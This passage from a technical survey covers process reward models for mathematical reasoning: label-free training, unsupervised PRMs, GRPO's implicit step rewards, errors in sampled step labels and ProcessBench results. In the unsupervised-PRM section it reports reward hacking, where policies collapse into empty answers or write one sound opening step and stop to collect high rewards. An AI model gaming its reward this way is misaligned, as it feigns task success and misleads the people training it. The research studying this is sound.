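Trained on the full Math-Shepherd dataset, FreePRM scored 53.0. The same base model scored 28.9 when trained on that dataset's sampled labels and 56.5 when trained on PRM800K. When choosing among solutions to MATH500 problems, FreePRM roughly matched PRMs trained on automatic step labels.

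The ProcessBench result is impressive for labels that took no extra sampling, but it may be fragile because the score did not improve steadily with more training data. It fell from 49.1 with 20% of the data to 41.7 with 40%, and passed 50 only with the full dataset. How often the model flagged errors also varied widely. On the hardest problems, it classified 83% of correct solutions as correct when trained on 40% of the data, but only 44% when trained on 80%.

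### Unsupervised PRMs: no reference answer either

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without the reference answer as well. Their training signal comes from a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which they prompt to mark each step "+" or "−". They don't ask it to write a verdict. They insert the marks that a proposed first error would imply, and read off the probability of each mark. For a first error at step $j$, the score is

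$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

and if there is no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^{+}$ over all the steps. If the probabilities of "+" after three steps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, an error at step 2 scores $\ln(0.9 \times 0.7) = -0.46$, and no error scores $\ln(0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.5) = -2.00$.

The researchers found that the language model judged better when it saw several marked solutions together, about 13 on average. They trained a PRM, which defines a probability distribution $p_\theta$ over the position of the first error, to propose positions that score well jointly:

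$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{j_n \sim p_\theta}\left[S(j_1,\dots,j_N)\right] + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

Here $N$ is the number of solutions in the batch, and $H_n$ is the entropy of the distribution for solution $n$, which rewards the PRM for spreading probability over several positions. With $\gamma = 1$, the PRM put almost all the probability on one position by step 400 of training, and with $\gamma = 9$ it hardly learned to favour any position over the others. The researchers used $\gamma = 3$.

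Joint scoring can give a very high score to calling every solution correct, or every first step wrong, because a language model that has just seen a run of identical verdicts assigns a high probability to the same verdict again. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the verdicts in a batch are of these two kinds.

One process reward model (PRM) was trained on PRM800K's solutions without the human labels. Its ProcessBench score averaged 48.4, compared with 37.2 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time. In Best-of-8 selection, its accuracy averaged 60.1%, compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained on the human labels. The Best-of-8 comparison is weak evidence about the value of the labels, since all ten reward models in it scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

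In reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with only the unsupervised PRM's rewards gave an average accuracy 4 points higher than training with outcome rewards. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with rewards from the PRM trained on human labels, it collapsed within 50 iterations into empty or near-empty answers, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. The same model showed no such reward hacking when trained with the unsupervised PRM.

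A general-purpose policy, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to exploit the unsupervised PRM after about 100 iterations by writing one sensible opening step and stopping. When asked for a coefficient of a parabola through two given points, it wrote only that it would start by using the two points, and received a reward of 0.98. Every step in such an answer is correct, so a PRM that checks only correctness does not penalize it.

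To find the cause of the difference, the researchers trained another PRM by ordinary supervised learning on the unsupervised PRM's labels. The empty answers did not return, but the policy now put its whole solution into a single step. The form of reward hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method.

### The step rewards inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that reinforcement learning from outcomes already assigns step rewards, even without a reward model. GRPO samples a group of solutions to a question and gives solution $i$, with outcome reward $r_i$, the advantage

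$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token in the solution gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

When several solutions begin with the same tokens, their updates to those tokens add up. For a set $G$ of solutions with a shared prefix and a mean reward of $\bar r_G$,

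$$\sum_{i \in G} a_i = |G|\,\frac{\bar r_G - \bar r}{s}$$

GRPO therefore treats the shared prefix exactly like a step with reward $\bar r_G$. When rewards are 0 or 1, $\bar r_G$ is a soft label computed from the group's own solutions.

Suppose four of six solutions to the baker's problem begin with the same correct step and only one of the four succeeds, while the other two solutions begin differently and both succeed. Then $\bar r = 0.5$, $s = 0.5$ and $\bar r_G = 0.25$. The four solutions that share the step have advantages of 1, −1, −1 and −1. These add up to −2, which matches the formula, $4 \times (0.25 - 0.5)/0.5 = -2$. GRPO therefore makes the shared step less likely, even though it is correct and one of the successful solutions depends on it.

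The equivalence assumes that the loss gives every token in the group equal weight and that the policy takes one update per batch. It also depends on exact overlap, so two solutions that express the same step in different words don't count as sharing it. Once a solution diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens receive only its outcome reward.

Sullivan and Koller checked how often solutions overlap while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All but 12 of 6,700 groups of six solutions contained a subset with a shared prefix, as did all 1,100 groups of 36. But a single shared opening word counts as a prefix, so these figures don't measure how much of the reasoning receives a separate reward. The share of tokens in overlapping prefixes grew as training made the solutions more alike.

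The factor $|G|$ gives common openings larger updates than rare ones. Sullivan and Koller propose λ-GRPO, which divides each token's loss by the number of solutions that share it. In the example, this reduces the push against the correct step from −2 to −0.5 but doesn't reverse it. They acknowledge that λ-GRPO only lessens this problem.

λ-GRPO did better than plain GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, which used models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and one training dataset. For the larger model, average accuracy was 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with plain GRPO in one setting, and 57.4% and 53.9% in another. The model scored 51.8% before training, so in the first setting plain GRPO made it worse and λ-GRPO improved it by 4 percentage points.

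## How sampled labels go wrong and what they inherit from the model

In the GRPO example, training made a correct step less likely because three of the four solutions that began with it failed later. Sampled step labels have the same weakness because they depend on what one particular completer does next, whereas a step's correctness depends only on the question and the solution so far. In the baker's problem, 96 − 72 = 26 is wrong whichever model writes the next line.

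*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases its criticism of sampled labels on this point. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues distinguish a reward model, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. They argue that training a PRM on sampled labels brings the principles of a value model into it.

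A better completer doesn't necessarily produce better labels. A perfect completer that checked everything it read would notice the 26, recalculate and answer 168, so even the wrong step would be labeled 1. Sampled labels separate right steps from wrong ones only when the completer can finish from a correct prefix but usually fails to repair a wrong one. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025), a study of the errors in sampled labels, treats the true label as the one an imagined perfect annotator would produce in the completer's place. That works only if the annotator continues from the earlier steps without correcting them.

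### How a wrong step gets a good label

False positives have several causes. The completer may notice the mistake and correct it, as one completion in eight did for the baker.

Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a question asks for the total area of two identical triangles with base 6 and height 4. A step in the solution gives the area of each triangle as 6 × 4 = 24, without halving the product, and a completion from that step then gives 24 as the total, without doubling it. The final answer is right, so the completion counts as a success for the wrong step.

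Lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions, also count as successes.

Some errors never affect the final answer. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to look for faulty calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. A solution that assumes without proof that an area is largest when two sides are equal lacks a justification, but the assumption is often true. Completions that build on it can reach the correct answer every time, so even a soft label will be close to 1.

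Studies of olympiad solutions suggest that errors of this kind are common. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human annotators found that most errors in solutions with flawed reasoning were logical fallacies or guessing. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) reports that solutions that included a final answer relied more often on proof by example and trial and error. Final-answer datasets consist of questions that invite such solutions.

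### How a correct step gets a bad label

The completer may fail to reach the correct answer from a correct step because it makes a later mistake or hasn't learned a theorem that the rest of the solution needs.

Correct early steps are more likely to be mislabeled than correct late ones. Suppose a completer gets each remaining step right 70% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. With ten steps to go, it succeeds with probability $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$, so the chance that all eight completions fail is about 80%. With one step to go, it succeeds 70% of the time, and that chance drops below 0.01%. The early prefix therefore usually gets a hard label of 0 even though it is correct. The MiPS paper suggests that poor estimates for the first steps may explain why its PRM's early scores were less useful.

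Zhang, Zheng and colleagues discarded every step after the first one labeled 0, so a false negative at step 2 removes all the later steps from the training data, including the one with the real error.

### Chance errors and bias

A sampled label can be wrong because eight completions are too few to estimate the success rate, or because the success rate itself is a poor guide to correctness. Sampling more completions helps only with the first problem. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p$ be the completer's true success rate. The expected squared error of a soft label $z$ from $N$ completions is

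$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z-c)^2\right] = (p-c)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

For a correct step in a hard question with $p = 0.1$, the first term, the bias, is 0.81. The second term, the chance error, is 0.011 with eight completions and 0.0014 with 64, so sampling eight times as many completions reduces the total error by only about 1%.

For hard labels, more sampling trades false negatives for false positives. The table gives the probability, $1-(1-p)^N$, that a step gets a 1.

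| Kind of step | $p$ | $N=4$ | $N=8$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step that the completer rarely repairs | 0.02 | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| Correct step in a hard question | 0.10 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Any step in a four-option question, with blind guessing | 0.25 | 68% | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |

With eight completions, the correct step gets a 0 about 43% of the time, and the wrong step gets a 1 about 15% of the time. With 64, the correct step almost never gets a 0, but the wrong step gets a 1 about 73% of the time. A language model that samples at random gives some probability to almost any continuation, including one that restarts the problem, so with enough completions nearly every step before the last would get a 1.

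Labeling errors also add up over a solution. If three correct steps come before the first error and each has $p = 0.1$, all three are labeled 1 only 18% of the time with eight completions. In the other 82% of cases, the labels place the first error too early.

### Comparisons with human labels

Math-Shepherd checked its automatic labels against 160 GSM8K steps labelled by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four completions per step and less accurate with more, which the paper attributes to false positives. This explanation is consistent with how hard labels work, since each extra completion gives a wrong step another chance to reach the right answer and be marked correct. But with 160 steps the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, so a small decline could be chance.

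Sampling was more accurate than older automatic methods on these steps, reaching 85.0% with a 13-billion-parameter completer and four completions. Matching a step's numbers to those in the worked solution was 75.0% accurate. Using a language model to test whether a step followed from one in the worked solution was 61.3% or 75.6% accurate, depending on the model.

Xie and colleagues found much lower accuracy on PRM800K. They used seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family to produce hard labels for part of its test set and compared these with the human labels. The table gives accuracy and F1 as percentages.

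| Completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1 | 54.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter completer did worse than the smallest one, which has 1.5 billion parameters but specialises in mathematics. Xie and colleagues report that the labels remained poor regardless of model size or the number of completions.

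These accuracies are weak, because giving every step the same label could have scored nearly 60%, and the best completer scored 66.5%. The accuracy and F1 figures together imply that neither right nor wrong steps made up more than about 60% of the total.

The F1 scores seem to measure how well the labels identify wrong steps, because they rose after a correction that could only change labels from 1 to 0. If so, labels from the 32-billion-parameter model identified at most about half of the wrong steps, while those from the smallest model identified at least two thirds but also marked more of the correct steps as wrong. One would expect this pattern if the general-purpose models recovered from errors more often, although Xie and colleagues did not report missed wrong steps and wrongly rejected correct steps separately.

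Several differences could explain the gap between 86% and these results. GSM8K problems are short and easy, and the Math-Shepherd completer had trained on data derived from the same questions. PRM800K contains harder problems, and its labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. The Qwen models also continued solutions that another model had written.

To find where the labeling errors fall, Ding and colleagues sampled eight completions per step from each of four completers for the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench. They then compared the first step labeled 0 with the first error marked by experts. They also sampled 16 solutions to each question from scratch to measure how often each completer could solve it.

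When the first 0 came too early, it was usually on a question that the completer rarely solved, as one would expect of false negatives. When it came too late with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the errors clustered on questions that the model usually solved, which Ding and colleagues attributed to its ability to correct mistakes. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the late errors were spread more evenly across questions it solved often and rarely.

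Labels were more accurate overall on questions that the completer usually solved. Even on those questions, the first 0 often missed the first mistaken step. It usually came slightly too late, and large misses were rarer than small ones. A completer may recover from the first mistake but fail after a second, in which case the first 0 falls on the second mistake.

None of these audits used a recent reasoning model as the completer. Such models often recheck earlier lines before they answer, so they may produce more false positives.

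### Right answers with flawed reasoning

A completion that succeeds from a wrong step without correcting it reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. Two studies by Alibaba's Qwen team measured how common this is. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models, and at least three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics examined each solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues later manually checked solutions from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of solutions with a correct final answer that contained at least one wrong step.

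| Problems | Twelve models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 32.2 | 27.4 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 51.8 | 43.4 |

The share rises with difficulty in both studies. Zheng and colleagues saw this rise in every model they used, and no model was much worse than the rest. The GSM8K figure of 3.5% comes from only 200 solutions, seven of them flawed, while each of the other figures for the twelve models comes from 500 solutions. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors on the same problems.

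Sampled labels rarely catch these errors. When a solution reaches the correct answer, its last step is labeled 1. An earlier step is labeled 0 only if every completion sampled from it fails, even though the original solution succeeded from the same point. Ding and colleagues found that, among solutions with no 0 labels, hidden errors were much less common on questions the completer usually solved.

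*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most mathematics benchmarks also miss flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer, because they compare only final answers. The paper uses "false positive" for a whole solution of this kind, whereas work on step labels usually uses it for a wrong step labelled correct.

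Human judgements of step correctness aren't perfectly reliable either. For GSM8K solutions that turned out to be error-free, the first three ProcessBench annotators agreed 96% of the time. For Omni-MATH solutions with an error, they agreed on its position only 48% of the time. Zheng and colleagues added up to two more annotators when the first three disagreed, and discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. The remaining solutions are the clearer cases, so an audit that uses ProcessBench provides little information about the disputed ones.

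### Steps with very few successes

A step gets a hard label of 1 even when only one or two of its 16 completions succeed, which is weak evidence that the step is correct. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* argues that most such steps are wrong, so their labels act like flipped labels, and that the few successes are accidents, such as a completion that later corrects the error. In the dataset it examines, VisualPRM's 3.2 million steps, completions succeed 86% of the time on average and only 3.57% of steps are labeled 0.

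The argument rests on a simplified model of training. Let $q$ be the true probability that a step with certain features is correct, and suppose that each label flips with probability $\eta$. For the ideal reward model, the expected squared size of the gradient from that step is proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta$$

The first term is largest for uncertain steps, which the model has the most to learn from. Without noise, a step with $q = 0.5$ has a value of 0.25 and one with $q = 0.99$ has a value of about 0.01, a 25-to-1 ratio. If 10% of labels flip, the values become 0.25 and 0.106, and the ratio falls to 2.4. At $\eta = 0.25$ the first term vanishes and all steps have the same value, so the size of the gradient no longer reflects how much the model has to learn from a step.

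The formula assumes the same rate of flipping for every step, so it can't show that flips cluster among steps with few successes. The researchers supported this claim with a training comparison, not with human labels. A PRM trained on a quarter of the dataset chosen for low average success rates did worse than one trained on a quarter chosen for containing both right and wrong steps. The two quarters had similar shares of steps labelled wrong, which suggests that positive labels based on few successes were less reliable. But the low-success quarter still produced a better PRM than a random quarter, so these labels did not make the data useless.

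A low success count doesn't by itself identify a wrong step. If the completer succeeds 5% of the time after a wrong step, the probability of exactly one success in 16 completions is 37%. If it succeeds 10% of the time after a correct step in a hard question, the probability is 33%. The two cases are nearly impossible to tell apart from the count, so the number of these labels that are reversed depends on how many hard questions the dataset contains.

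### What labels inherit from the completer

If the completer makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the solution, the labels can place the error at the wrong step. One problem in the paper by Xie and colleagues asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A solution correctly finds that 10101 = 3 × 3367 and 3367 = 7 × 481, then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. But 481 = 13 × 37, so the correct answer is 40.

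Suppose a completer also treats 481 as prime. Its completions from the first line factor 3367 correctly, stop at 481 and answer 484. Because they all fail, the correct first line gets a 0. More completions won't help if the completer nearly always makes this mistake. Using the same model to write and complete solutions, as in MiPS, makes shared mistakes especially likely. A different completer helps only if it gets right something that the first model gets wrong, and models trained on similar data may share many mistakes.

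The labels also depend on how hard each question is for the completer. A correct step may get a soft label of 0.9 in an easy question and 0.1 in a hard one. A PRM trained on these labels can lower its loss by learning to recognise hard questions, without learning anything about the steps.

The accuracy of the labels also depends on whether the completer has already trained on the questions. Math-Shepherd fine-tuned LLaMA2-70B on the GSM8K training set and used it as the completer for the 160 hand-labelled steps, then repeated the experiment with the questions behind those steps removed from the training set. The soft labels were much further from the human ones the second time. The paper concludes that a completer should learn the questions in advance.

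That advice makes sense when most errors are false negatives, because a completer that has trained on the question finishes correct solutions more reliably. But a completer that has memorised the answer may give it even when the prefix contains an error, which would replace false negatives with false positives. The experiment also suggests that the 86% accuracy is too optimistic for new data. The completer in that test had trained on MetaMath, an expanded version of a training set that included the test questions, and it would not have this advantage on a newly written dataset.

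The evidence on whether larger completers produce better labels is mixed. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, larger completers produced soft labels closer to the human ones, but Xie and colleagues found no reliable benefit from size. This may be because the older models mostly went wrong by failing to finish correct solutions, which happens less as models improve, whereas newer models also reach the right answer after a wrong step, and improvement makes that more common. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also used different problems and measures.

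### Errors in the dataset itself

A wrong reference answer can reverse the labels for a whole question. Suppose the dataset gave the answer to the baker's problem as 170 dollars instead of 168. Seven of the eight completions from the mistaken subtraction continue with 26 rolls. If they add correctly, they answer 170 and count as successes, so the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.875. Completions that correctly find 24 rolls count as failures and lower the labels of the earlier, correct steps. A stronger completer makes this worse because it reaches the true answer more often.

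ProcessBench gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions that annotators judged correct throughout but whose final answers did not match the reference answer. These made up under 1% of cases, mostly on olympiad problems. But the annotators could see the reference answer and its worked solution, which may have discouraged them from disagreeing with it.

Answers can be hard to check even when the reference answer is correct. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) excludes Omni-MATH problems whose answers describe a family of solutions, such as all positive integers whose prime factors leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. A program can easily reject a correct answer that describes the same set in different words. If it rejects every completion, every step gets a 0, as if the completer could not solve the problem.

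The question may also be faulty. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Wong and colleagues, 2025) argues that work on mathematical training data has focused on generating correct reasoning and answers and largely overlooked whether the questions are valid. If a question omits a necessary condition, no valid solution leads to the reference answer. The labels then measure how often the completer makes the same assumption as the person who wrote the answer.

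### Transfer to stronger models

If sampled labels mainly reflected one completer's weaknesses, a PRM trained on them should be of little use to a better model. The MiPS paper tested this by training a PRM on labels from PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of PaLM 2. It then used the PRM to choose among solutions from two models that solved more problems than PaLM 2-S when unaided. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

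| Model that wrote the solutions | No selection | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 61.6 | 78.7 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| PaLM 2-L | 80.7 | 89.4 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.5 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 89.1 |

The PRM beats majority voting for both stronger models, so the researchers concluded that it had not become overly biased towards PaLM 2-S's mistakes. But the ORM, which was trained without sampled step labels, transfers almost as well. The PRM leads it by 0.5 points for PaLM 2-L, or about seven problems out of 1,319, and by 1.1 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

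Transfer was less successful on the MBPP programming problems. The PRM raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 42.4% to 57.4% using only the scores of the last three steps. It raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy only from 66.2% to 68.2%, compared with 67.6% for the ORM.

These results are good evidence that imperfect labels can help a stronger model choose answers. They don't show that the labels are accurate for individual steps, because the experiment counted only correct final answers and programs. A PRM that gave high scores to lucky guesses and unproved assumptions could have done just as well.

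## What reward models trained on sampled labels can and cannot detect

ProcessBench is the best-known test of how well a PRM detects wrong steps, and PRMs trained on sampled labels do badly on it.

### How ProcessBench works

Zheng and colleagues collected 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 to problems from each of MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half of the solutions in each set reach the reference answer. The model under test gets a question and a solution, and must return the position of the first wrong step or indicate that there is none. The models that wrote the solutions broke lines in different places, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to move the breaks so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning. Solutions average five to nine steps, depending on the set.

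A general-purpose language model can be tested with a prompt that explains the task. A PRM outputs only scores, so its answer is the first step that scores below a cut-off. For two PRMs with continuous scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best result on GSM8K and applied it to all four sets.

Write $A_{\text{err}}$ for the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact position of the first error, and $A_{\text{cor}}$ for the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. The score for each set is their harmonic mean:

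$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{err}}\,A_{\text{cor}}}{A_{\text{err}} + A_{\text{cor}}}$$

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy at locating errors, not of precision and recall. It is low if either accuracy is low. One PRM accepted 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors, so its F1 is 7.7, while the ordinary average would be 49.5. The overall ProcessBench score is the average F1 over the four sets.

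Best-of-N requires much less of a PRM than ProcessBench does, because the PRM only has to rank solutions to the same question, and only the top one's final answer counts. Suppose a PRM has learned to estimate value, so that it scores correct steps at about 0.9 in an easy question and about 0.2 in an olympiad question. On ProcessBench, with a cut-off of 0.5, it would mark the first step of every correct olympiad solution as an error. In Best-of-N, the low scores affect all the candidates for that question, so the best one can still rank first.

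### Human, judged and sampled labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran both tests on PRMs trained with labels from three sources. They started each PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

The sampled labels used 860,000 solutions written by Qwen2-Math-Instruct models, with completions from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. For the judged labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked the same solutions step by step, stopping at the first error. The human labels came from PRM800K, which supplied about 264,000 examples after the researchers removed overlaps with the test set. They also trained a PRM on Math-Shepherd's public dataset.

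The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on seven benchmarks by Best-of-8 selection among solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Examples | Best-of-8 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
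| Sampling (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Excluding the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's older data, the PRMs rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The one trained on sampled labels is the best at selecting answers and the worst at detecting errors, while the one trained on human labels is the reverse. The human-labelled PRM beats the sampled-label PRM by 16.4 points on ProcessBench but trails it by only one point on Best-of-8. Majority voting solved 66.2% of the Best-of-8 problems, more than any of the four PRMs, and a perfect selector would have solved 74.7%.

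The fairest comparison is between sampling and the judge, because they labelled the same solutions. The PRM trained on the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher on ProcessBench, but 13.1 points lower on GSM8K. Part of the judge's advantage may come from the knowledge in a 72-billion-parameter model. When Zheng and colleagues prompted that model to find the errors itself and took a majority vote over eight attempts, it scored 61.2, so the PRM trained on its labels gained only part of its ability to find errors.

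PRM800K also has different questions and solutions, so something other than its labels could explain its lead over sampling. Familiarity with the test questions is an unlikely explanation, because all of PRM800K's problems come from MATH, yet its lead is largest on the olympiad sets.

The PRM trained on Qwen's sampled labels has the highest F1 of the four on GSM8K, at 74.0, but falls below 20 on both olympiad sets. On OlympiadBench it located the first error in 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of correct ones. The judge-labelled PRM accepted 97.1% of the correct solutions and the human-labelled one 87.3%. Such false rejections would be expected if completers often fail after correct steps in hard questions, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

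The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data rarely flagged any step as wrong, so it accepted 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but located only 7.4% of the errors.

More data of the same kind doesn't seem to solve the problem. Replacing Math-Shepherd's data with the larger Qwen dataset raised the average ProcessBench score from 28.9 to 40.1, but the Qwen data also came from newer models. The Qwen team got 40.2 with about 3 million examples of its own sampled labels.

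### Why answer selection hides the fault

A PRM can select answers well without finding errors, because a complete solution ends in an answer, and some answers look more likely than others. Suppose eight solutions to the baker's problem end in 168, 170 or 1,680 dollars. A model trained on many word problems could reject 1,680 as too large without evaluating the steps. On harder questions, a strong base model may recognise the right answer, or at least the form a right answer usually takes.

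Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested for this tendency by checking where each PRM gave its lowest score. For Math-Shepherd's released PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM (an implicit PRM trained on outcome labels), the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer. In a solution of five to nine steps, a lowest score placed at random would fall on the final step 11% to 20% of the time.

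When a solution's score is the minimum or the product of its step scores, the lowest step score has the most influence. These PRMs often give their lowest score to the final step, so the solution's score often depends mainly on its ending. A low score there can be correct, since the final step can contain the first error, but in ProcessBench a large share of first errors come early, within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH.

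An ORM shows more directly that a model can be good at choosing answers but poor at finding errors. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, trained to score whole solutions, reached 68.9% in the Best-of-8 test, 2.7 points above majority voting. On ProcessBench, where it had to score solutions one prefix at a time, it reached only 38.9. It is much better than the human-labelled PRM at choosing answers and much worse at finding errors, though it has ten times as many parameters.

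A model can also be good at finding errors but poor at choosing among solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, scored 71.5 on ProcessBench. But when it marked every step, choosing the solution with the highest share of correct steps solved only 65.3% of the problems, fewer than majority voting did. This was partly because solutions with every step marked correct all tie for first place. Comparing solutions in pairs raised the figure to 67.6%.

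Best-of-N evaluation can penalise a PRM for judging steps correctly. Suppose a question has two candidate solutions. One reaches the reference answer through an unjustified assumption, and the other is sound until a small arithmetic slip in the last line. A careful PRM should reject both, but if it ranks the assumption as the worse fault, it selects the solution with the wrong answer and is marked wrong. Such cases aren't rare, since more than a quarter of the correct answers on olympiad problems come from solutions with a wrong step.

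### Right answers with wrong steps

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the reference answer despite a wrong step. They are a useful test because the final answer gives no sign of the error. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues measured how often each PRM identified the error. Only seven of these solutions come from GSM8K, so the table omits that set. The last column averages the other three sets, weighted by their number of solutions.

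| PRM | Step labels | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data | sampled | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral | sampled | 13.8 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek | sampled | 18.1 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Math-Shepherd's released PRM | sampled | 12.8 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14 |
| EurusPRM, stage 1 | none (implicit) | 25.5 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 21 |
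| EurusPRM, stage 2 | none (implicit) | 27.7 | 18.0 | 20.8 | 21 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | human | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 33 |

The PRMs trained on unfiltered sampled labels miss at least 86% of these errors. Their training data would have labeled most such steps as correct, since the solutions containing them still reached the right answer. Training on human labels more than doubles the detection rate but still leaves two thirds of the errors undetected. Of the PRMs tested, only the Qwen team's two models trained on filtered labels detected more than half.

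The implicit PRMs look better than the sampled ones here, but they also raise many false alarms. On OlympiadBench, the two EurusPRM versions accepted only 19.8% and 18.0% of the correct solutions. A PRM that flags four out of five correct solutions will find some real errors by chance, especially when many errors come early. The EurusPRM versions average 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, about the same as Math-Shepherd's released PRM at 31.5. A different cut-off might change the balance between missed errors and false alarms.

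On MATH, the human-labelled PRM located 48.0% of the errors in all flawed solutions and 50.0% of those in flawed solutions with right answers, so whether the final answer was right made little difference. The same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's data located 18.9% and 9.6%. A step's score can't depend on an answer that comes later in the text, so the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data seems to be better at spotting errors that lead to a wrong answer than errors that don't. The released Math-Shepherd PRM shows a smaller gap on MATH and almost none on the olympiad sets.

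Some of these solutions may not derive their answers. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes "miracle steps", in which a model jumps to a correct answer that the preceding lines don't support. The paper probes models for the answer directly and traces these jumps to recall. A reward model that recognises the same answer may not mark the jump as an error.

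### When answer selection is enough

Gadetsky and colleagues reply that a process reward model can be useful without locating errors perfectly, because people mostly use these models to select answers and train policies. Their Best-of-8 comparison supports this, since all ten reward models scored within a point of each other. Selecting answers with RLHFlow-DeepSeek solved 60.0% of the problems, and selecting with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B solved 60.6%, although the two models' ProcessBench scores are 26.6 and 73.5.

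The tie partly reflects the scoring rule. Gadetsky and colleagues scored each solution by its last step, which discards the PRM's scores for earlier steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used solutions from the same generator but multiplied the step scores, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat RLHFlow-DeepSeek by 67.6% to 64.9%. The scoring rule may not explain the whole difference between the two results, because Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used seven benchmarks and Gadetsky and colleagues used three. Still, error detection can help selection if the scoring rule uses it.

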